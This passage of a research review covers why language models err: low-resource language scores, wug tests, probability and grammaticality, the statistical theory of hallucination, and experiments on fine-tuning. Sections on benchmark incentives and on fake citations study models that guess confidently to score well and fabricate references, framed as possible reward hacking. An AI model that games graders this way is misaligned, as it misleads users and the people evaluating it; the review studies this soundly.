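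These scores closely follow each language's share of Common Crawl, which stands in for its share of the training text because most developers do not publish that figure. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of the share is 0.86. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in share counts equally. German has about 60,000 times Fijian's share, and the difference between their scores averages roughly 0.12 per tenfold increase. Without the Indo-European languages, the correlation is still 0.84, so it does not simply reflect how closely a language is related to English.

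A correlation of 0.86 accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. The quality of the text can also matter, and can apparently compensate for a lack of quantity. Maltese makes up only 0.003% of Common Crawl but scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues think it scored so high because there are many carefully made translations between Maltese and other languages, since it is an official language of the European Union.

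A language's small share of the training data may also lead to errors by affecting how a model splits words into tokens. OpenAI's recent models need 8.4 times as many tokens per character for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, as for English. A model that builds words from more pieces has more chances to combine them wrongly, although M-GATE does not test this.

The translation test also doesn't measure grammar directly. The raters see only the original English sentence and the one translated back, so ungrammatical Fijian in between doesn't lower the score if the meaning survives. The same model translates in both directions, and a model that invented "gaothmhoill" might well turn it back into "windmill". The scores do show how much command of a language a model has, and this is improving for the less-documented languages. Between the oldest and newest models in the test, released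 from May 2024 to June 2026, the average score for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 to 0.51. For the nine best-supported languages other than English, it rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

### Is the grammar itself too hard?

Languages with little text may also have more complicated grammar, and either could explain a model's errors. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) uses the wug test, which psychologists devised for children, to separate the two explanations. A child sees a made-up creature called a wug, then two of them, and has to complete the sentence "Now there are two ...". A child who answers "wugs" must be applying a rule, because nobody has taught them the plural of "wug".

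Pantelidou and colleagues made up 30 nouns in each of four languages by changing the first consonant of real words, so that English "rocket" might become "bocket". They asked six models and 160 native speakers, 40 per language, for the plurals. They also scored each language's complexity, based on how many distinctions its grammar requires and how much it expresses through word endings.

| Language | Speakers | Complexity score | Human accuracy |
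|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 84.8% |
| Spanish | about 488 million | 0.41 | 95.7% |
| Greek | about 12 million | 0.49 | 94.8% |
| Catalan | about 8 million | 0.42 | 90.9% |

Five of the six models did about as well as people overall, and significantly better in English. Some of the human errors in English were typos, such as "macumber" for "mucumbers", which the models did not make. The sixth, BERT, an older design that fills in missing words, failed in every language. Four models got every Spanish plural right. This is good evidence that models learn grammatical rules and do not just store the forms they have seen.

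The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. The number of speakers predicted accuracy better than the language's complexity did. If complexity were the main factor, English should have come first and Greek last. The clearest evidence is that the models were significantly less accurate in Catalan than in Spanish, although the two languages have nearly the same complexity score. Many of the models' Catalan errors were failures to adjust the spelling, such as "fronjes" for "fronges", a mistake Catalan speakers also made.

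However, Pantelidou and colleagues assumed that languages with more speakers have more training text, and did not measure the text itself. They acknowledge that Catalan has a strong online presence for its size. If Catalan has more text than its number of speakers suggests, a lack of data is a weaker explanation for its last place. English also ranked below Spanish despite having three times as many speakers. Pantelidou and colleagues attribute this to invented words such as "sungus", which resembles "fungus" and led both people and models to answer "sungi". A language's regularity seems to matter as well as the amount of training text, but four languages are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

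In an earlier wug test by Weissweiler and colleagues in 2023, GPT-3.5 did better in German than in English, although German plurals are more complicated and English has far more text. Neither complexity nor the amount of data predicts this result. Together with M-GATE, the wug tests support the view that data matters more than complexity, but they do not show that only data matters.

### Probability and grammaticality

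Hu and Levy found in 2023 that asking a model whether a sentence is correct can underestimate what it has learned. Researchers can instead measure the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They usually compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and models generally give the correct sentence a higher probability.

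Researchers dispute whether this shows that a model represents grammaticality as such. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* that minimal pairs make probability look like a better test than it is. If only the grammar of a sentence can be wrong, low probability will coincide with bad grammar. They therefore took 50 correct sentences and gave each four other endings, only one of which broke a grammatical rule. They measured how much each ending raised the sentence's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, in eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

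| Ending of "John was craving a glass of ..." | What is unusual about it | Average result for endings of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| cold water | Nothing | Baseline |
| cold beer | Slightly less common phrase | No significant difference from the baseline |
| water cold | Ungrammatical word order | Higher surprisal in all eight models |
| cold tears | Odd thing to want | Similar to "water cold" in seven models, higher in one |
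| cold laptops | Makes no sense | Higher than "water cold" in all eight models |

The models distinguished correct sentences from ungrammatical ones. But a low probability could equally mean that a sentence was strange or senseless, and the probabilities for the different endings overlapped heavily. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability cannot serve as a measure of grammaticality. Their experiment tested only one kind of grammatical error, in which the last two words of a sentence were reversed, so other errors might be easier to distinguish.

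Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a theory that explains why probability mixes these things. A writer starts with a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. In simplified form:

p(sentence) = sum of p(message) × p(sentence | message) over all messages it could express

Suppose that one sentence in a million expresses a certain common message, and that writers make a particular grammatical mistake in 1% of those sentences. The ungrammatical version then has a probability of one in 100 million. A correct sentence whose message occurs only once in a billion sentences has a probability of at most one in a billion, so the ungrammatical sentence is at least ten times as probable. For example, people write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", where the verb should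 agree with "key", more often than they write many elaborate correct sentences.

Rare words have a similar effect, because their low probability lowers the probability of the whole sentence even when its grammar is correct. Leivada and colleagues list word frequency as one factor that affects surprisal, although it had no significant effect in their data. That may be because the correct endings they compared, such as "cold water" and "cold beer", were all fairly common.

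The theory also explains why minimal pairs work. In the example above, the correct and incorrect versions express the same message, so the message's rarity affects both equally. If writers use the correct version the other 99% of the time, it is 99 times as probable. "Cold water" and "cold laptops" express different messages, so comparing them mostly measures how plausible the messages are. The two sides therefore agree that a single sentence's probability does not show whether it is grammatical, but they disagree about how much a well-matched pair can show about what the model has learned.

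*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines hidden states, the thousands of intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a sentence and then uses to calculate word probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the hidden states, to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

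Tests of the probe used six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or not. In English, the probe separated acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones better than probability did. It did worse than probability when both sentences were grammatical but only one was plausible. This would be expected if the probe detects grammar while probability reflects both grammar and meaning. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with the sentences' probabilities.

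*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests more strictly whether probability is the explanation by training the probe on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical and fail on new sentences, while one that detected grammaticality should lose little accuracy.

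A probe that passes this test shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it to choose words or to answer questions about grammar. This may be one reason models can perform poorly on M-GATE.

The probe that Wang and colleagues trained on English also worked to some extent in six other languages. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen acceptable sentence above a randomly chosen unacceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 83% in Swedish, 70% in Japanese and 65% in Russian, compared with 66%, 59% and 47% for scores based on the probability the model gave each sentence. Part of what the model learns about grammar therefore seems to be shared between languages, which could help with languages that have little text to train on. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, possibly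 because English makes up so much of the training text that the model represents other languages partly in terms of English.

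## The statistical theory of false answers

A model can work out the plural of a noun it has never seen, because millions of sentences follow the rule for plurals, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday, which follows no rule. Mathematical results based on this difference predict which false answers pretraining should produce. Most of these results are by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology and their colleagues. A separate argument is that post-training has not removed these false answers because of how developers grade chatbots.

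### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes predicting text from writing it. Its example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a chatbot makes up a whole sentence of this kind, the sentence will almost certainly be false, because a person eats only a few things in a few places on any given day. Pretraining rewards good prediction, and a chatbot then uses the same probabilities to write.

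Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all of them correct. Of these, 800 concern 100 well-known people, whose birthdays appear eight times each. The other 200 concern 200 people whose birthdays appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. If another birthday statement arrives from the same sources, how likely is it to concern somebody new? Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953:

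share of new facts ≈ facts that appear exactly once / all statements = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

The method works because the next statement to arrive is in much the same position as one taken out at random from the 1,000. The birthday in the removed statement is missing from the other 999 only if it was one of the 200 that appear once, which happens 20% of the time. The estimate divides by the number of statements, not people. Two-thirds of the people in this example appear only once, but the well-known ones come up more often, so the share is still 20%. This method estimates what statisticians call the missing mass.

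The training loss pushes a model to set aside the same share of its probability for birthdays it has not seen. If u is that share, the part of the average loss that depends on u is

−0.2 log u − 0.8 log(1 − u)

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when u is 0.2. A more cautious model with u at 0.01 has a loss of 0.93, and one that only repeated birthdays from its training text would have an infinite loss at the first new one. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies of real text in this way.

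However, the model cannot distinguish true new birthdays from false ones. Even when it names a real person, only one of the 365 possible dates is correct. False dates therefore make up 364/365 of the 20% it assigns to new birthdays, so 19.9% of the birthdays it writes are false, even though every birthday in its training text was correct.

The general theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

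hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies of real text. The third term accounts for made-up statements that happen to be true, and the last accounts for an unrepresentative sample. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and at most one fact per document. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely than another.

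These corrections can be large. With 1,000 documents, 7/√n is 0.22, which exceeds the 20% in the example, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a collection that small. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, regardless of the collection's size. The theorem is informative only for facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

A later theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap. It covers questions as well as free-standing statements, and it counts "I don't know" as a valid reply:

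hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 / (false answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

N is the number of training examples. If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements concern birthdays that appear only once, their share is 0.20. Subtracting the corrections of 0.005 for false answers and 0.015 for sample size leaves 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

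Kalai and Vempala use a deliberately crude program to show that no proof could establish a much higher minimum hallucination rate for every calibrated model. In the birthday example, the program would memorise the training facts, repeat one of them 80% of the time and pick an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It would be almost perfectly calibrated and would hallucinate at most 20% of the time.

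Whether more data lowers the minimum depends on the kind of fact. Country capitals appear so often that almost none appears only once, and models rarely get them wrong. More text about the same 300 people would also repeat birthdays that had appeared only once. But a larger collection also adds new people. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the items appears exactly once however large the collection gets. In that case, a model trained on more text would get more birthdays right, but a new birthday statement would be just as likely to be about someone absent from the training text.

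The theory does not explain made-up references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications appear many times, on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' references, so the lower bound on false answers about them should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. This is plausible, but it means that the missing mass sets only a minimum rate of false answers and cannot account for all the false answers above that minimum.

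### Why grammar improves and rare facts do not

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to errors of every kind by comparing writing with an easier task. A judge sees a mixture of statements, half taken from correct text and half picked at random from all the plausible errors, and has to say which are valid. "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error, and so is a false birthday. Any language model can act as this judge. If E is the number of possible errors, the judge accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that

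error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of errors in what the model writes, and the misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong about statements from the mixture. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so V/E is small when there are many more possible errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with the share of real text that those statements make up.

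The proof follows from the two ways the judge can be wrong. It may accept an error because the model gives that error a probability above 1/E. Each error makes up only 1/(2E) of the mixture, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there, which gives the factor of 2. The judge may also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose that such statements make up 20% of real text. About 20% of a calibrated model's output, give or take δ, must then consist of statements below the threshold. Very little of this can be valid, since there are V valid statements and each of those below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors.

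In the birthday example, a model with no information about a person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date for that person, including the right one. Correct statements make up half of the mixture and 20% of them concern such people, so the judge is wrong 10% of the time. Each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364. The minimum error rate is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.19 − δ, which is nearly the same as the result from the missing mass.

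For spelling and grammar, the same formula gives a minimum error rate near zero. If the judge misclassifies one sentence in 1,000, the model's minimum error rate is at most 0.2%. Every page of English repeats the same rules, so the judge gets better at grammar with each page, whatever its subject, but no number of pages about other people will reveal a stranger's birthday. This is the theoretical reason why more data has nearly eliminated grammatical errors in English but not false answers. However, a minimum near zero doesn't ensure that a model will write correctly, and the evidence that models do so comes from tests.

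Grammatical errors can also come from a model whose design is too limited to capture the rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, most language models were trigram models, which predict each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues compare the openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A model could use more context by counting longer sequences of words, but the amount of text it needs grows exponentially with their length. Neural networks that process the whole sentence avoid this problem.

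Trigram models rarely produced convincing falsehoods because most of their output was gibberish. Later models could produce plausible false answers because their grammar was better.

Some false answers have the same cause as the trigram errors, and a better model can remove them. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Other false answers repeat errors in the training text. The theorem does not cover these because it assumes that the text is correct. Kalai and colleagues expect such errors to raise the rate of false answers further.

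Language itself also contains both rules and arbitrary facts. In the Irish translations, for example, the models had learned the rule for compounds but not the word for "benchmark". In a language with little text, more of the words and irregular forms appear once or never, so the theory suggests that models will make more errors there. Kalai and colleagues do not extend their theory this way, but the extension is consistent with the close relationship Burkert and colleagues found between translation scores and a language's share of the web.

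This minimum error rate does not depend on a model writing one token at a time. A model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to guess if it does not know the date, but Kalai and colleagues argue that people also produce one word at a time, and that any method of fitting a model to the frequencies of text would lead to the same errors. Exposure bias can add more errors, but removing it would not lower the minimum.

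### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" about strangers' birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading chatbots discourages this. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will still outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

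Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one from school examinations, which is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero, the average score for answering is

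p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence, t, the examiner therefore sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) The table shows how this penalty changes the average score for answering.

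| Chance that the answer is right | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | Abstain |

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong answer and t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold.

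Earlier research on chatbots had included penalties of this kind, but Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty. Otherwise a model that guesses often scores best under a small penalty and one that often declines to answer scores best under a large one, so developers could keep arguing about which penalty to use. A model told the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, calls such questions "open rubric". Kalai and colleagues also want to build the penalties into the main benchmarks, because the existing separate hallucination tests have little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

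Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing a false statement. The later version of their paper illustrates the effect on rankings with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, yet had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Searching the web does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than an abstention when the search finds nothing.

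The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows the best strategy for a test-taker who wants the highest score, not that chatbots guess for this reason. They would do so only if benchmark scores influenced how developers build their models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores do, because developers choose data, designs and training methods that raise them. This seems likely, but only experiments that change the grading can establish how large the effect is. Developers are also free to grade models differently in their own training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and an explanation that puts much of the blame on public benchmarks suits their employer. New benchmark rules would also leave another possible cause in place, which is that people who rank chatbot answers reward false ones when they don't notice the errors.

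Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their remedy. Users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it has to be, so a model that behaves well when the question states a penalty may not do so in ordinary use. The right penalty also varies with the harm an error could do. A made-up meaning for an abbreviation does little harm, while an overestimate of how much weight a lift can carry could kill someone. A score with only three outcomes also can't properly grade a hedged reply such as "probably in the autumn".

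### What "inevitable" means

Kalai and Vempala state that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, which pretraining produces. If δ, the measure of miscalibration, were above zero, the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero. Post-training has other objectives and may not keep it there.

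The bound can stop applying when a model abstains. Suppose a model gives the right date for everyone in its training text and answers "I don't know" to the 20% of questions that are about strangers. It never states a falsehood, but the replies to such questions in the training text are dates, so the model's replies no longer match the frequencies of real text. Here δ rises to 0.2, and the minimum error rate falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues give an even simpler example, a program that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

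The theorem's use of "calibrated" is misleading. A model is usually called well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model can meet that standard, assign its best guess at a birthday a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and abstain for that reason. It would still be miscalibrated under the theorem's definition, because it abstains more often than the writers of its training text did.

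Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough. A person's "I don't know" reflects what that person knew, which has little to do with what the model has learned. The model would learn how often people abstain on each kind of question. The theorem for arbitrary facts already allows for such replies in the training text, and the minimum error rate still depends on how many facts appear once.

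Miscalibration allows a model to make fewer errors but does not guarantee that it will. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala treat this loss of calibration as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations. But in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper, Vempala presents it as a harm, because grading "I don't know" as an error encourages confident guessing. Both are possible, since a model can lose calibration by abstaining more or by becoming too sure of its guesses. The GPT-4 charts don't show which happened, because they cover only the choice between A, B, C and D, and the kind of calibration in the theorem is very hard to measure in a real chatbot.

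Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a stronger conclusion with a different argument. They treat both a language model and the truth as computable functions, meaning procedures that a computer can carry out to turn any question into an answer, and they count any difference between the two as a hallucination. No language model can learn every computable function, so a model used for problems of every kind must sometimes be wrong.

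The standard technique for proving results like this, diagonalisation, starts by numbering all possible models 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all possible questions in the same way. The correct answer to question n is then defined as something that none of the first n models would answer. Model 1 is therefore wrong about every question, and model 500 is wrong about every question from the 500th on. Any model a developer could build is somewhere on the list, so neither more data nor a better design can produce one that avoids these errors.

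Here "inevitable" means that for some set of correct answers, every model makes mistakes. This doesn't show how often mistakes occur in practice, and the correct answers in such a proof are chosen only to make the models fail. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the conclusion also applies to real chatbots. If they are right, every chatbot fails on something, but not necessarily on birthdays or the questions people actually ask.

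*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. The paper proves an even stronger theorem, in which a single set of correct answers makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions, but argues that the probability of a hallucination can still be negligible. Infinitely many questions can be a tiny share of those that users ask. For example, a chatbot that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, and almost nobody would notice.

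The other dispute is over whether an abstention counts as a hallucination. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" is a hallucination if the true answer is 1912, because it differs from that answer. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information, so an honest abstention never counts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* draws the same distinction. It holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. The two sides can both be right, since no chatbot can answer every question correctly, but one that declines often enough need not state falsehoods. Declining too often makes a chatbot less useful, however, and one that always answers "I don't know" helps no one, even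 though it never hallucinates.

### Saying something new

If calibration is what forces a model to hallucinate, giving it up might seem to be a cure. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the framework of Kalai and Vempala this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Since the framework assumes that all the training data is true, a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They prove that the reverse almost always holds too:

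average hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/U)

Suppose that only one in a million of the possible statements missing from the training data can be true. A model that produces these unseen statements 20% of the time must then, on average, state falsehoods at least 19.99998% of the time. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, it will mostly produce false ones, because nearly all of them are false. If it concentrates on a single statement, it has no basis for choosing a true one.

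This bound depends on neither calibration nor the size of the training data. Without one of its assumptions about unseen facts, the earlier theorem's guarantee weakens as the data grows and eventually disappears, so a large enough dataset might have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that still makes new statements. More data can lower the hallucination rate only by leaving the model fewer new statements to make.

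The theory's weak point is its assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could contain, and nothing about its meaning makes it true or false. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a chatbot can correctly add numbers that nobody has added in print, every time, because arithmetic follows rules. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts from their theory for this reason. Most of what a useful chatbot writes is new at least in its wording, so the innovation rate of a real chatbot would greatly overstate how often it is wrong.

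Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on simple models that count sequences of two to seven words, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges marked as failures. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, not whether its claims were true, so the experiment measured broken or incoherent text more than false statements. Das and Srivastava also say the relationship may not hold for modern chatbots.

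Another branch of theory shows that new statements need not be false when the valid ones follow a pattern. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a program that sees only correct examples from an unknown language. In their theory, a language is a set of strings, and the unknown language belongs to a given collection of such sets. The program may never be able to identify the language, but they proved that it can eventually produce new strings that all belong to it. Later work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found that, for many collections of languages, a program that avoids invalid strings has to leave out some valid ones.

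All these programs learn only from correct examples and get no feedback when they produce something wrong. Das and Srivastava suggest that innovation leads to hallucination only when such feedback is missing. Post-training can provide it where a person or program can check the answer.

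## Experiments that separate the causes of made-up answers

According to the theory, a model may make up an answer because it lacks the fact or because its training has taught it to answer anyway. Both causes usually apply at once, so a wrong answer alone does not show which matters more. To find out, researchers change one possible cause and hold the others fixed.

### Fake citations: inability or incentive?

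*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this with references to research papers and court cases. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. References make an answer look well supported whether or not they exist, so training could teach a chatbot to invent them if nobody checks them when grading its answers. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, statistical tests and rules for excluding data before querying any model, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

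The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine equally. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are about works that do not exist. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure work and cannot have memorised a nonexistent one, so if inability were the only cause of fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both. The honest replies differ, however, because only the obscure work has a correct reference. Naboulsi predicted that if incentives mattered, post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate would be strongest.

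The main analysis used three open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each had four versions, saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences and at the end of post-training. All 12 versions answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 replies with 40,840 references. A program looked up the references in databases, and a language model with web search checked those the program had not confirmed.

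For obscure works, the estimated share of replies with at least one fake reference rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. But contrary to the main prediction, it rose about as steeply for well-known works. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more versions from the Llama and Qwen families raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction. This is stronger evidence against the specific prediction than against incentives in general as a cause. A grader who counts references without checking them would reward a fake one equally on all three kinds of question, and training on such grades could produce a general rise.

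Most of the rise came from supervised fine-tuning, after which the odds of a fake reference were 10 times the base model's. They were 17 times the base model's after each of the later stages. Training on preferences, where a careless grader could do the most harm, therefore added less than imitating example answers did. The base models are a poor standard of honesty because they seldom cite anything. The OLMo base model gave a reference in 5% of its replies, and the final version did so in 76%.

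Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. When the prompt asked for at least two references, the share of replies with a fake reference rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained versions. In the base versions it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. A prompt that asked for a long, thorough answer without mentioning references raised the post-trained share only to about 45%, so length explains the smaller part of the effect. Naboulsi had predicted this difference between base and post-trained models, and it held in all three fields. Checking references exactly as registered gave a smaller rise, from 31.7% to 57.2%. The Qwen base model, which was added later, was an exception. Its share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, as if it were post-trained, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

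Fake references could also have causes other than a reward for them. Post-trained models follow instructions, and a model that cannot look anything up can obey a request for references only by writing some from memory. A reply with more references also has more chances of including a fake one, which explains part of the effect. In the 15-version analysis, the odds ratio comparing the prompt's effect on post-trained and base versions fell from 6.8 to 2.3 when the number of references was held constant.

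Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would favour the post-trained models. A scoring program that used only surface features, such as the number and format of references, scored the final OLMo version above the base version in 86% of 3,600 pairs, as predicted. This fell to 52% when both replies had the same number of references. A grader like this would reward replies for having more references, but the experiment does not show that the developers' actual training did.

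The fabrication rates are uncertain. The automatic verdicts were right about 72% of the time in a hand check of 150 references, which Naboulsi labelled alone. The language model that checked references also became more likely to label them fake partway through the study. The comparison between training stages is more reliable, because a statistical test found no sign that this shift affected some stages more than others.

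### Teaching a model new facts

Much of the rise in fake references came with supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the examples used at that stage contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In 2023, Schulman suggested that such examples train a model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that errors increased with the proportion of new facts in the fine-tuning data.

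Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced that result and looked for its cause. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model each question 20 times, with varied examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it got right every time (known) or never (unknown). They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when they fine-tuned only on known facts, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. A larger Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

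Learning new facts might make a model less accurate on facts it already knew by teaching it to answer without knowing, by using up its room to store facts, or by interfering with similar old facts. To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places lay in real countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the codes reduced it by at most 4. Both sets gave the model equal practice at answering and equally many facts to store, so neither a habit of answering nor a lack of room explains the difference.

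Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory, in which each name has a numerical representation and learning a new fact also shifts the answers for names with similar representations:

change in an answer's score for an old name = effect of the new fact on that answer × overlap between the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names overlap. A code pushes just as hard but overlaps much less with Milan. Replacing parts of the invented names with pieces of code gave intermediate cases, and the damage followed the overlap. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

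| New names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The effect is smaller in ordinary post-training. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. The model could originally answer every test question, so the experiments measure only forgetting. They do not rule out the possibility that fine-tuning teaches models to guess about things they never knew. Kang and colleagues found some support for this in 2024. Their fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies to unfamiliar questions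 in the fine-tuning data.

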